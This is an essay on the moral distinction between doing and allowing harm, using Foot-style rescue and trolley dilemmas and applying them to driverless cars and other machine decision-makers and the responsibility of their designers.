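# Harming One to Save Five: Rockslide-Type Dilemmas in Self-Driving Cars and Other Machine Decision-Makers

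## Killing one to save five and the distinction between doing and allowing harm

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. Most deontologists accept a constraint against doing harm, a rule that forbids harming someone even when the harm would prevent greater harm to others. Philosophers often test this rule on cases in which killing one person would save five. Since the 1960s they have argued about what surgeons, judges and tram drivers may do in such cases. Self-driving cars, rescue robots and other machines could now face similar choices, though their designers decide much of their behavior in advance. How the constraint applies to machines depends on how it applies to people and on why anyone should accept it.

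Suppose a rockslide has cut off five people, who will die unless a vehicle reaches them soon. Someone is stuck on the only road there. The driver can run over that person and save the five, or stop, in which case the five die. This case, called Rockslide here, is an illustration, not a published example. It is modelled on Rescue II, a story the British philosopher Philippa Foot told in 1984. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot imagined a jeep hurrying along a narrow, rocky road towards five people whom the tide is about to drown. A lone person on the road is "in no danger unless from us". In a Rockslide-type dilemma, an agent must either kill one person to save five or refuse, in which case the five die of a threat the agent did not create.

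### The human cases

Foot paired Rescue II with Rescue I, in which the jeep is again on its way to the five when the driver hears of another person who needs rescuing from a separate danger. There is no time to save everyone. Foot thought it clear that this driver should go on and leave the one to die, and equally clear that the driver in Rescue II must stop. But driving on leaves one person dead and five alive in both stories, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference.

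Foot's explanation relies on "fatal sequences", chains of events that lead to someone's death. In Rescue I the one person dies of a sequence already under way, which the driver allows to continue. In Rescue II the driver would start a new one. The usual terms for this contrast are doing harm (bringing it about through one's own conduct) and allowing harm (failing to prevent harm from another source). Foot found the same contrast in medicine. A doctor may refuse one patient the whole supply of a scarce drug because five others need only a fifth of it each, but may not cut up one patient to get spare parts for five. Philosophers now call the spare-parts case Transplant. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a surgeon could save five patients with failing organs by killing a healthy sixth patient and giving them that patient's organs.

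In the best-known case of this kind, from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on the track ahead and one on the other. Nearly everyone agrees that he should steer towards the one. Foot asked why a judge may not similarly frame and execute an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Her answer was that the driver will injure someone whatever he does. His duty not to injure the five conflicts with his duty not to injure the one, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge can avoid injuring anyone, so he is choosing between injuring one person and failing to aid five. Because both of the driver's options involve doing harm, his case is consistent with the distinction between doing and allowing harm, although it looks at first like a counterexample.

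The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1985 that a driver who leaves the trolley on its course kills the five rather than letting them die, because he drives the trolley into them. But she also described a case in which the choice falls to a bystander who is not driving the trolley but is standing next to a switch. The bystander lets five people die if she leaves the switch alone and kills one if she throws it, yet most people still think she may throw it.

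| Case | What threatens the five | Saving the five | Refusing to act | Common verdict on saving them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockslide (and Rescue II) | The rockslide (the tide) | Kills one | Lets five die | Wrong |
| Rescue I | The tide | Lets one die | Lets five die | Right |
| Transplant | Organ failure | Kills one | Lets five die | Wrong |
| Trolley driver | The trolley he is driving | Kills one | Kills five | Right |
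| Thomson's bystander | A trolley she is not driving | Kills one | Lets five die | Permissible, though Thomson later disagreed |

The bystander's options match those in Rockslide and Transplant, but the common verdict on her case is different. Kamm (2024) treats this as a problem about what the constraint rules out, if it does not rule out turning the trolley. Foot suggested that diverting a fatal sequence differs from starting one. On her view, we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even a fire that would kill more people than the flood, but we may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people would drown.

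Thomson later gave up the common verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in 2008 she gave the bystander another option, to turn the trolley onto herself. Few of us would do that. Thomson argued that if we would not sacrifice ourselves, we may not sacrifice a stranger instead, any more than we may steal someone's wallet to give the money to charity. She held that turning the trolley remains wrong even when the bystander has no way to sacrifice herself. Fitzpatrick replied in 2009 that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but that the reasons to limit the damage remain compelling.

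Even if the bystander may turn the trolley, that doesn't show that doing harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. Kamm imagines a case with five people on each track. Clearly the bystander may not turn the trolley in this case, but either choice would be permissible if killing five were no worse than letting five die.

Rockslide does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. A vehicle that runs over the person on the road creates a new danger for someone who was safe, rather than diverting the rocks, so someone who accepts turning the trolley can still reject driving on. The contrast between the driver and the bystander matters more when the agent is a vehicle, because a car may itself be about to kill the five or may only be in a position to rescue them.

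### Drawing the line

Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's relation to the harmful sequence of events. An agent does harm by initiating the sequence or by sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by refraining from preventing the sequence or by removing an obstacle to it. Foot rejected the view that doing harm means acting and allowing harm means not acting. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow someone else to spoil it. And a doctor who switches off a respirator performs an action, though morally the case may look just like letting the patient die.

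The American philosopher Warren Quinn relied more on the idea of action. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) focuses on the agent's most direct contribution to the harm, the one that best explains it. The agent does harm if that contribution is an action, by the agent or by some object, and allows harm if it is a failure to prevent something.

Jonathan Bennett proposed a more deflationary test. Roughly, an agent does harm if most of the ways she could have moved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most of them would not. Quinn answered with two cases about a man called Henry. In the first, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, unless Henry moves. In the second, any movement by Henry will trip a motion detector and set off the explosion. Bennett's test counts keeping still in the dust case as doing harm and moving in the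 detector case as allowing it, which seems backwards. Quinn also thought that Henry may keep still in the dust case if five other lives depend on it, but may not move in the detector case to save five. Still, one of Bennett's cases supports his test. Someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. Keeping still there looks very much like killing her. So an agent that keeps still is usually, but not always, only allowing harm.

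The problem is harder when the agent created the danger, unlike the driver in Rockslide, who had nothing to do with the rocks. Nathan Hanna discusses a case, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone has put poison in a teapot and could still warn the victims. If only one person is going to drink from it, she must apparently warn that person even when she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. But if five people are about to drink, and she can reach them only by driving over an innocent, unconscious person on a narrow mountain path, it still seems wrong to drive on. Having caused the threat gives her a stronger reason to rescue than a passer-by has, but apparently does not permit her to kill someone else on the way.

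### Why the line might matter

A clear distinction may still lack moral significance, and Foot explained the significance of hers by appealing to two kinds of rights. Negative rights are rights against interference, and positive rights are rights to goods or help. Neither kind is absolute. For example, one may destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading. But interfering with someone typically requires more justification than withholding help. In Rockslide, the five may well have a claim to rescue, and the driver would be wrong to turn back if the road were clear. Their claim is outweighed because saving them would mean killing someone who has a stronger claim not to be killed.

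Quinn argues that the negative right is stronger by considering the person trapped on the road. If morality allowed others to kill him whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his own body. Even when others had to leave him alone, the reason would be that he stood to lose at least as much as they stood to gain, not that he had authority over his body. His body would in effect belong to the community, to use as the general interest required. For his body to be his own, his say over it must be able to prevail over the greater needs of others.

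Frances Howard-Snyder objected in 2002 that Quinn's argument does not single out negative rights. One could just as well divide rights into those of children and those of adults, give one group precedence, and so give somebody's wishes some protection. That seems arbitrary, but she thought Quinn had given no better reason for dividing rights into negative and positive.

Fiona Woollard (2013, 2015) tried to supply the reason. Starting from Foot's sequences, she asked what makes a fact about someone's behaviour part of a harmful sequence rather than a background condition for it. Her answer is that the fact must be substantial, meaning that it is by its nature suited to be part of a sequence. In her case Push, Bob pushes a boulder, which rolls down a hill and crushes Victor. Bob's push, the boulder's motion and its impact on Victor form an unbroken chain of substantial facts, so Bob does harm.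 In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling, and Bob could put something in its way but does not. The absence of a barrier belonging to Bob is a non-substantial fact, so it is a condition for Victor's death but not part of the sequence, and Bob allows harm. If Bob instead removes a barrier that belongs to Victor, its absence can count as part of the sequence, in which case Bob does harm.

Woollard then connected this with ownership by distinguishing two kinds of imposition. Bob's pushing the boulder is causal imposition, because his behaviour intrudes on something that belongs to Victor. Normative imposition occurs when morality requires Bob to put his body or property at Victor's service, so that Victor's needs intrude on what belongs to Bob. She argued that people's bodies and belongings are really theirs only if they are protected from both. A constraint against doing harm protects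 them from causal imposition, and a permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition.

This answers Howard-Snyder better than Quinn did, because it explains what is special about being harmed as opposed to being left without help. In Rockslide, however, the two halves of the argument do not matter equally. The argument there rests on respect for the trapped person, since a driver who stops is not protecting a vehicle or sparing anyone effort. That makes it easier to extend to an agent that has no body or interests of its own to protect.

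A recent proposal does not rely on the claim that killing is worse than letting die. Henning (2025), in *Killing, letting die, and normative inertia*, argues that changing course is harder to justify than staying on track. Killing one person to save another is then wrong simply because it is no better than letting the other die, and a change of course is justified only by something better. This works neatly for one life against one, but when five lives are at stake, a defender has to explain why killing one is not better than letting five die. It is also unclear what "staying on track" means for a driver, since the vehicle in Rockslide kills by continuing along the road.

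### Double effect

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is often confused with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm an agent intends as a means is harder to justify than harm the agent only foresees as a side effect. Double effect offers a simple explanation of the tram and judge cases. The driver foresees that the man on the track will die but does not need him to, so if the man found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not try to kill him. The judge needs his victim to die, so if hanging failed, he would have to kill him some other way.

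Foot had once found such arguments conclusive and came to think that they ran two things together. People can do harm that they do not intend, as the tram driver does. They can also allow harm that they do intend. Her example is someone who decides not to feed a starving beggar because medical researchers need bodies. (Foot thought this last case wrong too, so intention does matter sometimes. Her claim was that it cannot account for the whole pattern.)

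Rockslide separates the two distinctions better than Transplant does. The surgeon kills the victim and also uses the victim's body as a means, so the operation is wrong under either principle. The driver in Rockslide has no use for the person on the road, and the rescue would go better if that person rolled clear. On most readings of double effect, the death is therefore a side effect, and the doctrine by itself gives no clear reason to stop. One could object that driving over someone is too close to crushing them for the driver to intend the first and not the second. Foot herself mocked a similar excuse, in which trapped cave explorers dynamite a fat man out of the exit and plead that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. But the explorers have to remove the man, whereas the driver needs only the road. Anyone who thinks the driver must stop will probably need the distinction between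 doing and allowing. Another of Foot's examples supports this: we may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many, although the poisoning is a mere side effect.

### The case against the distinction

Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, reject all of this. In their view, if nothing else is at stake in Transplant, the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient, and the driver in Rockslide ought to drive on. They also complain that deontologists have no intelligible reason for their verdicts. *What a way to go*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses deontology of settling questions of life and death by "clearly irrelevant metaphysical properties".

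James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The two men are otherwise alike, and Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that when ordinary killings are worse than letting someone die, something else, such as the motive, makes them worse. Michael Tooley had argued in 1972 from other pairs of cases with the same design.

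Foot replied that Jones owes the child help, both out of charity and because adults have a special duty of care towards children, and that nothing excuses him from giving it. He and Smith breach different duties and may be equally wicked. Even if they are, it does not follow that the two duties always give way under the same conditions, and in the Rescue cases they do not. Quinn similarly argued that an act can be easier to justify than another without being less bad when it is unjustified. For example, the police can acquire a right to enter your home more easily than your neighbours can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no less bad, and is perhaps worse.

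Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, pointed out that Rachels's argument works only if a factor that matters in one case must make the same difference in every case. This assumes that each feature of an act adds a fixed amount to its moral total, but the features might multiply or combine in a more complicated way. Kamm doubts even Rachels's first step, that Smith's act is no worse than Jones's failure to act. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith if that could somehow bring the drowned child back, but she does not think the same of Jones.

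Together, these replies seem enough to keep the bathtub case from refuting the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but they do little to show that the distinction is correct. A deontologist still needs something like the arguments from ownership to show that.

The intuitions also face a psychological challenge, because they may come from the way a case is worded. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When a treatment plan was described as saving 200 for certain, 72 per cent of respondents chose it over a gamble. When the same plan was described as one under which 400 would die, only 22 per cent did. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and perhaps killing looks worse than letting die only because killing looks like a loss and letting die looks like a missed gain. Kamm replies with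 a Rockslide-type dilemma in which you are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches town, and a healthy person is blocking the road. All six stand to lose a life they now have, so letting the five die would also be a loss, yet driving over the one still seems wrong.

### Absolute and moderate constraints

If the constraint survives these objections, there is still the question of how strong it is. Kamm explains that a side constraint, in the usual sense, takes priority over the greater good rather than being weighed against it, so one may pursue the good only in ways that respect the constraint. An absolute constraint allows no exceptions. This is a problem because, as D'Alessandro notes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, it forbids killing one innocent person even to save a million. Many contemporary deontologists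 therefore prefer moderate deontology, on which the constraint is strong but gives way when enough is at stake.

One way to state the moderate rule is to give harm that an agent does a heavier weight than harm that the agent allows. Let *m* be that weight. An agent may then kill *k* people to save *n* others only if

*n* > *m* × *k*.

A simple consequentialist sets *m* at 1, and for an absolutist no finite number is high enough. A moderate needs an *m* of at least 5 to forbid driving on in Rockslide, where *k* is 1 and *n* is 5. D'Alessandro's examples are compatible with a much higher *m*, since they treat killing one to save one as unacceptable and killing one to save a million as possibly acceptable.

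Threshold deontology is closely related to the weighted rule, but it keeps the constraint in full until the losses from respecting it reach some level *T*, at which point consequentialist reasoning applies instead. The two rules agree about many small cases but disagree about large ones. If *m* is 1,000 and *T* is 1,000 deaths, the weighted rule forbids killing 100 people to save 10,000, because 10,000 is far less than 1,000 × 100. The threshold rule permits it, because the loss is already past *T* and 100 deaths are fewer than 10,000.

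Neither rule has a natural value for its number, so critics can fairly ask why it should be 1,000 and not 900. Absolutism needs no such number, but nearly every act carries some small chance of killing somebody, and a ban on all such acts would forbid almost everything. The exact number hardly matters in Rockslide, because five lives are so few that an absolutist and almost any moderate would both tell the driver to stop.

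## A driverless car on a rescue run

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes a case much like Rockslide, but involving a driverless car. The car is taking a passenger to hospital down a very narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. The car cannot swerve, so it must either crush the pedestrian or stop, in which case the passenger will reach the hospital too late and die. The car did not make the passenger ill, so the threat to the passenger comes from elsewhere, as does the threat to the five in Rockslide. Woollard compares this case, Hospital Driverless Car, with Hospital Trolley, in which a human driver is taking the passenger to hospital and an innocent person is trapped on the track.

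### Why the car must stop

Woollard thinks that the trolley driver has to stop, and that the car has to stop too. Any ethics of driverless cars that let the car crush the pedestrian would be "utterly implausible". (Strictly speaking, nobody can make moral demands on a car unless it is a moral agent. To say that the car must stop is to say something about how people may design it, or about which designs the law should allow on the road.)

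The rest of the argument is an inference to the best explanation. The trolley driver has to stop because driving on would be doing harm, and the person on the track has a protection against that. The simplest way to reach the same verdict about the car is to explain it the same way, so the car's driving on must also be a kind of doing harm, and the pedestrian must have the same protection against it.

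Both cases have one life on each side, so they are a weak test of how strong the protection is. A car that only counted lives would be indifferent, and even the slightest preference for not killing would make it stop. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) reports in a footnote an example with unequal numbers, from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. A community fits its ambulances with an AI-controlled braking system, and nobody can then prevent an ambulance from running over innocent pedestrians when stopping would lead to the deaths of a greater number of patients on board. Mogensen and MacAskill say it would intuitively be wrong to install the system. This is about as close to a driverless Rockslide as the published examples come, and like Woollard's case it derives from an ambulance example of Frances Kamm's.

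A consequentialist could accept both verdicts and still reject the explanation. A car that can override its own brakes for the greater good will sometimes do so by mistake, perhaps because it has misjudged how ill the passenger is, and people who know about such cars may be afraid to cross the road. These are good reasons to build cars that always stop, and neither depends on a special objection to doing harm. Crushing the pedestrian still seems wrong if we suppose that the car never makes mistakes and that nobody finds out, but our intuitions about such a car are probably less reliable than our intuitions about a trolley driver.

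### Doing harm through an object

The explanation also has a gap. Constraints against doing harm normally protect people from other people. As Woollard points out, someone drenched by heavy rain or struck by lightning has not had their rights infringed. A driverless car is not much like a person or the weather, so a defender of the constraint has to explain why it applies to the car.

One way to fill the gap is to find a person who does harm by means of the car. In Rescue III, a useful case from Warren Quinn's 1989 paper, a train is carrying the agent towards five people who are in imminent danger of death. The agent sees someone trapped on the tracks and could pull a cord to stop the train, but freeing that person would take too long to save the five. If the agent does nothing, the train will run the person over. Quinn nevertheless thought that letting the train continue would violate the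 constraint, because the agent controls it and wants it to go on for the sake of the five. He called this combination of control and intention "a kind of complicity".

The designer of a driverless car could be in a position similar to the one in Rescue III. Suppose a rescue car will drive over anything in its path unless someone teaches it to stop for people, and its designer leaves it that way to save more patients. On Quinn's analysis, it makes no difference that the designer wrote no instruction to kill, since the designer could have stopped the car and chose not to for strategic reasons.

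Woollard agrees that people can do harm through objects while doing nothing themselves, but thinks Quinn chose the wrong conditions for when this happens. In a case called Rolling Log, a log is gathering speed down a steep hill towards my enemy. I could stop it by putting a large stone in its path, but I want my enemy to be hurt, so I do nothing. This may well be wrong, but I seem to be maliciously allowing harm rather than doing it. If so, control and intention together are not sufficient for doing harm. They don't seem necessary either. A driver who is too distracted or frightened to swerve when the car skids towards a pedestrian doesn't intend to hit anyone, yet we would say that the driver did the harm.

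A defender of Quinn could reply that the log in Rolling Log was never under my control in the relevant sense. I could have obstructed it, as any passer-by could, whereas the agent in Rescue III is riding the train and has a hand on its brake. That seems fair, but it makes "control" mean something close to what Woollard proposes instead. On Woollard's view, we identify drivers with their vehicles, treating a car as an extension of the driver's body, so the driver counts as doing what the car does.

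The skidding driver is a harder case for Quinn, and more relevant to real cars. Few designers will decide to let a car run someone over for the sake of five patients. Much more likely, nobody thought of the trapped pedestrian, or the car learned something its designers did not expect. Under Quinn's test this would not count as doing harm, because nobody had the relevant intention, but under Woollard's it might.

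It is unclear with whom we should identify a driverless car. The passenger, owner, manufacturer and programmers are all connected with it, but none of them is related to it as a driver is to an ordinary car. Woollard thinks that our existing concepts may not settle the matter, and that society may have to adopt a convention. The convention could name some person or company that counts as doing whatever the car does, or it could treat the car itself as if it were an agent, so that its behaviour triggers the constraint even when no human being has done harm. Sven Nyholm has suggested something closer to the first option. He thinks that if people can still adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, they are collaborating with it as its supervisors, and we can hold them responsible much as we hold superiors responsible in human hierarchies.

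It may sound suspicious to settle by convention whether someone's rights protect them from a car, and Woollard has two answers. The first is that we may have done this already, since it is hardly a fact of nature that motorists do whatever their cars do. The second relies on Woollard's theory that the constraint exists because people's bodies belong to them. Extending the constraint to rain clouds would give people either a meaningless claim against the clouds or a claim that others shelter them, which would give them authority over other people's bodies and belongings. Extending it to driverless cars does neither, because the pedestrian claims only not to be run over.

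### Machines that are not agents

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves start from a very different position in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017). They place events on a continuum from intentional human acts to natural disasters, and put what autonomous machines do nearer the disasters. They argue that agency requires intentional action, which requires acting for a reason. Acting for a reason, in their view, requires beliefs, desires or similar attitudes, and these require conscious experience, which machines lack and will lack for at least the immediate future.

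If that is right, nobody can sensibly praise or blame a machine, and the only moral claims that apply to its behaviour are about how good or bad the results are. The best world is then one in which machines act like maximising consequentialists, and the rescue car drives over the person on the road because five survivors are better than one.

This alone does not mean that anyone should build such a car, since designers are still subject to moral constraints. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves imagine a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha, and find it hard to see how designing and deploying it could be less wrong than killing her oneself. Their view and Woollard's therefore have much the same practical implications for a designer who knows what will happen on the mountain road. The two views differ on whether anything is wrong with the killing apart from what the designer did, and on what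 follows if the designer does not know what will happen.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that machines can be agents. On List's definition, an intentional agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. It need not be conscious. Companies and states can meet these conditions, and so can driverless cars. A responsible agent must also be able to make moral judgements and respond to them, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. List did not think that AI systems met this standard in 2021 but saw no reason in principle why they never could. If a car did meet it, the constraint against doing harm would apply to the car directly.

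List still holds designers responsible, because creating a system is one of the roles that bring responsibility for what it does. But everyone's combined responsibility may be less than we would assign to a human who did the same thing, leaving what philosophers call a responsibility gap. List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check the AI's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability cannot plausibly fill a gap by itself, because one must first justify holding the group in question responsible.

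This dispute is mostly about who should answer for a death, and matters less to what the car should do when it reaches the pedestrian. Someone could agree with Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that the car is no more an agent than a landslide is, and still think the people who send it out owe it to pedestrians to make sure the car stops.

### What an empty car may have to do

The discussion so far has covered what protects the person in the road. The distinction between doing and allowing harm also includes a permission to let harm happen, and this permission changes more than that protection when the car has no driver.

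Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a motorcyclist skidding across the road towards a crowd of pedestrians on the pavement. If an automated vehicle brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist instead, it will kill the motorcyclist but deflect the skid, leaving the pedestrians unharmed. Keeling presumes that braking is permissible, since it would be "too demanding" to require the vehicle to intervene and kill the motorcyclist. Keeling offers the case as a counterexample to the view that avoiding harm is all that matters in collisions.

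Woollard agrees that the case is morally different from one in which a car must hit either one pedestrian or five, but asks who would find the requirement too demanding if the vehicle is empty. If ramming the motorcyclist would be wrong because of the motorcyclist's rights, then nobody may require it, but "too demanding" is a strange way to put that, because the phrase suggests a burden on the agent. A human driver might complain of such a burden even if killing the motorcyclist were permissible, but when the car is empty there is no driver to bear it.

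The burden might fall on someone else. If people disagreed about whether ramming was permissible, the car's owner or programmer might be blamed or sued for an unjust killing. Engineers might also struggle to make a car intervene here without making it misbehave elsewhere. Woollard supposes instead that people generally agree intervening is permissible, that the law protects those involved, and that the engineering is manageable. Under those conditions, it does not seem too demanding to allow driverless cars on the road only if they minimise traffic deaths whenever possible.

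On Woollard's general theory, people may allow harm because their bodies belong to them and are not at everyone else's service. A driverless car's body does not belong to it in that way. List argues that machines without consciousness do not matter for their own sake and can have at most derivative rights, and Woollard finds this highly plausible. Derivative rights, like those of a university, exist because they serve the interests of those who do matter. Giving a car the right not to help in an accident would not seem to serve anyone's interests.

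The programmers do not have to use their own bodies to help anyone either. They already have to make the car respond ethically in such situations, and requiring them to program it to act rather than refrain does not in itself give them more work. That leaves the owner, who might lose the car. But a permission to withhold one's property is much weaker than a permission to withhold one's body, and societies regularly attach conditions to owning and using dangerous things.

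This is a problem for Keeling's counterexample. If the only reason to brake is that ramming is too much to ask, that reason doesn't apply to an empty car, which should then do what a harm-minimiser would do. To show that something besides harm matters even when the car is empty, Keeling needs the motorcyclist to have a claim against being killed that the crowd's need does not override. Woollard sets aside whether the motorcyclist has such a claim. The question is difficult because the motorcyclist is endangering others, and many people think it easier to justify killing someone who is a danger to others, even blamelessly, than killing someone who is merely in the way. The trapped pedestrian in the hospital case is not endangering anybody, so a requirement to ram the motorcyclist would not imply a requirement to crush the pedestrian.

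### Passengers

Woollard then changes the example by putting people back in the car. The car can now prevent the crash without killing the motorcyclist by driving into the path of the skid, but this would put its passenger at risk. A human driver who has to block the skid must decide to risk their own life, whereas a passenger in a driverless car just sits there while the car moves. So nobody is asking the passenger to do anything, despite the strong intuition that this is too much to ask of them.

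According to Woollard, a passenger is protected in a different way from a driver. A driver may allow harm to others rather than put their own body at risk for them. A passenger is instead protected by a constraint against doing harm, which gives them a right that others not endanger them by using the car they are sitting in.

The new rule resembles double effect but does not fit it exactly. The rescue does not need the passenger, since an empty car would block the motorcyclist just as well. Woollard compares a variant of the case in which someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge to stop a trolley. In the variant, the person on the bridge is inside a large metal sphere, and the weight of the sphere, not the person's body, stops the trolley. Pushing the sphere still seems hard to justify.

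The change from permission to constraint probably matters in practice. People can choose not to use a permission, and a driver who blocks the skid at great personal risk is a hero. A car that did the same with an unwilling passenger would wrong that passenger, however many pedestrians it saved. A natural solution would be to let passengers agree to such risks in advance, though few might do so.

Antti Kauppinen (2021) argues that passengers should get much less protection. Kauppinen thinks that a neutral third party who can redirect an ordinary car heading for an innocent bystander must do so, even if this kills the driver, because the driver is responsible for creating the risk. He argues that users of driverless cars are similarly responsible for risks, so their cars should shift danger from outsiders onto them. Woollard agrees that responsibility for risk matters but thinks it also matters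 that the driver would count as killing the bystander. Kauppinen's argument applies when the car itself is the danger. The passenger who happens to be near the skidding motorcycle did not create that danger, so the argument is no reason to sacrifice them.

### Rockslide without a driver

Rockslide can now be rerun with an empty rescue vehicle. If the road is clear, turning back is harder to justify than it would be for a human driver, who could refuse to go on because more rocks were likely to fall. The empty vehicle has no one on board who could be killed, so its designers may have to make it continue through the rocks, even if it will probably be wrecked by the time the five are safe.

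The person stuck on the road has just as strong a claim not to be killed when the car has no driver. Respect for that person was the reason to stop in the original Rockslide, and that reason still applies. An empty vehicle therefore has a stricter duty to rescue than a person has, but the same constraint against killing.

Putting the five on board would not justify driving on. Woollard protects passengers from being endangered by the car, but if the car stops, they die of their illness or injury. Owning the car would not help them either. In the version of Push that Woollard uses here, Bob has been bitten by a poisonous snake and will die unless he gets past the boulder to a hospital, but he still may not roll the boulder onto Victor. If people may not kill a stranger themselves to get to hospital, they can hardly be entitled to a car that will do it for them.

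These verdicts depend on what justifies the constraint. Woollard sorts defences of the distinction between doing and allowing by whether they appeal to something about the victim, the agent, or both. Foot and Quinn appeal to the victim's rights, which are the same whether or not a person is driving. Samuel Scheffler appeals to the agent, arguing that people need the distinction to understand themselves as subject to moral norms. A machine presumably has no such need. If this need were the constraint's only basis, letting a computer drive might make a wrongful killing permissible, which is hard to believe when the same vehicle would crush the same person for the same reason. A defender of an agent-based account could avoid this conclusion by treating the designer as the agent, so it matters what designers do when they program a car.

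### Is programming a kind of doing?

A driver who stops in Rockslide refrains from killing, but a designer who makes a car stop acts, by writing or training the rule that makes it stop. If that counts as doing harm to the five, then both programs involve doing harm. The designer would be choosing between killing one and killing five, like Foot's tram driver, and ought to kill the one. The constraint would then almost never apply to machines, because every choice about their behaviour would be a choice between doing one harm and doing another.

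The argument fails because performing an action is not the same as doing harm. A hospital director who writes a rule against taking organs from healthy patients performs an action, and some people who need organs will die as a result, but the director has not killed them. Foot's and Woollard's accounts both distinguish between the designer's two options. A car programmed to drive on crushes the person on the road. If it is programmed to stop instead, the five die of something that was happening to them anyway, and the stationary car matters to their deaths only because it is not there to help.

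Still, some stopping rules would be ways of killing. Someone who hacked into an ambulance and made it stop on a clear road would interfere with help that belonged to the patients, much as Bob would if he removed Victor's own barrier. The rule in Rockslide is different as long as the five had no claim to a rescue that required driving over someone. The rescue service might also wrong the five if it hid the rule and they would otherwise have called for a helicopter, but the wrong would then be the deception.

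So a designer who programs the car to stop allows the five to die. It does not follow that a designer who programs it to drive on acts as wrongly as a driver who runs the person over. Francis and Karhu argue against what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that people may program a machine to do something if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it in the same situation. They point out that programming gives the machine a disposition, which it might exercise many times or never, rather than causing one particular act.

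They begin with effects that a disposition can have before anything triggers it. Suppose everyone knows that police robots will respond to any kidnapping with overwhelming force, killing kidnappers and hostages alike. There may then be no kidnappings, so it may be permissible to program the robots that way, even though no human officer could permissibly order such a response in an actual case. Deterrence doesn't help in Rockslide, because rocks don't respond to incentives and the person on the road is stuck.

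The chance that the situation will never arise might seem more relevant. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves suggest that as a harm becomes less likely, the constraint against imposing it may weaken faster than its probability falls, while the reason to provide a benefit weakens only in proportion to the benefit's probability. It might be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing a billion headaches. On this view, designers could perhaps ignore the constraint if driverless cars very rarely have to choose between respecting rights and saving lives.

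Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming and reasons to benefit differ in this way. They also point out that designers do not program one car at a time. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting into a certain kind of situation and a company sells 100,000 of them, the chance that none ever does is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045 per cent. The company can expect about ten such cases and be nearly certain that there will be victims, though it doesn't know who they will be.

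Not knowing who will be harmed may matter in itself, and Francis and Karhu's most interesting argument rests on this. Three unconscious patients with blood types A, B and AB have a disease that will soon enter an A, B or AB stage, the same one in all three patients. Each stage is equally likely. The stage will be harmless to the patient whose blood type matches it and fatal to the other two. A drug would reverse this, killing the patient who would have lived and curing the others. Once the stage is known, giving the drug means killing one healthy patient to save two, and most people would balk at that. But suppose someone has to decide now, before the stage is known, whether to program a medical robot to give the drug later. Programming the robot to give it cuts every patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and seems permissible.

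Something similar is true of Rockslide if six people are each equally likely to end up in any of the six positions. Each has a 5/6 chance of dying if the car stops and a 1/6 chance if it drives on, so all six would have reason to prefer a car that drives on.

There are two reasons to doubt that this justifies building it. The first is that the analogy with the medical robot is imperfect. To show that giving the drug is permissible, Francis and Karhu imagine splitting it into three drugs, each of which affects only one patient. Each drug is a good bet for the patient who takes it, as a dangerous operation can be for someone with cancer, so it is permissible to give each one, and therefore all three. Running someone over cannot be split up this way, because a rule that lets the car drive over a particular person does nothing for that person, who benefits only from the rules that let it drive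 over everybody else.

The other reason is that the same argument would also support policies most people would find abhorrent. The ruthless ambulances could be in every resident's interest in advance, but under certain conditions, so could a machine that selected healthy people and killed them for their organs. Francis and Karhu mention both cases. They claim only that being in everyone's interest in advance gives a policy some justification, and they take no position on whether it always makes the policy permissible. People also aren't equally likely to be in every position. Someone who walks to work along the mountain road every day takes more of the risk than someone who only drives.

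Johann Frick would reject the ruthless car for a more general reason. Under his Decomposition Test, people may adopt a procedure only if they could justify each of its steps to everyone at the time of that step. The test treats a programmed machine as a stand-in for a human agent. By the time the car reaches the person on the road, the fact that they might have been one of the five is no comfort to them. Francis and Karhu reply that asking whether a machine's behaviour is justified is a category mistake. People can justify programming and deploying the machine, but after that there may be no human action left to justify.

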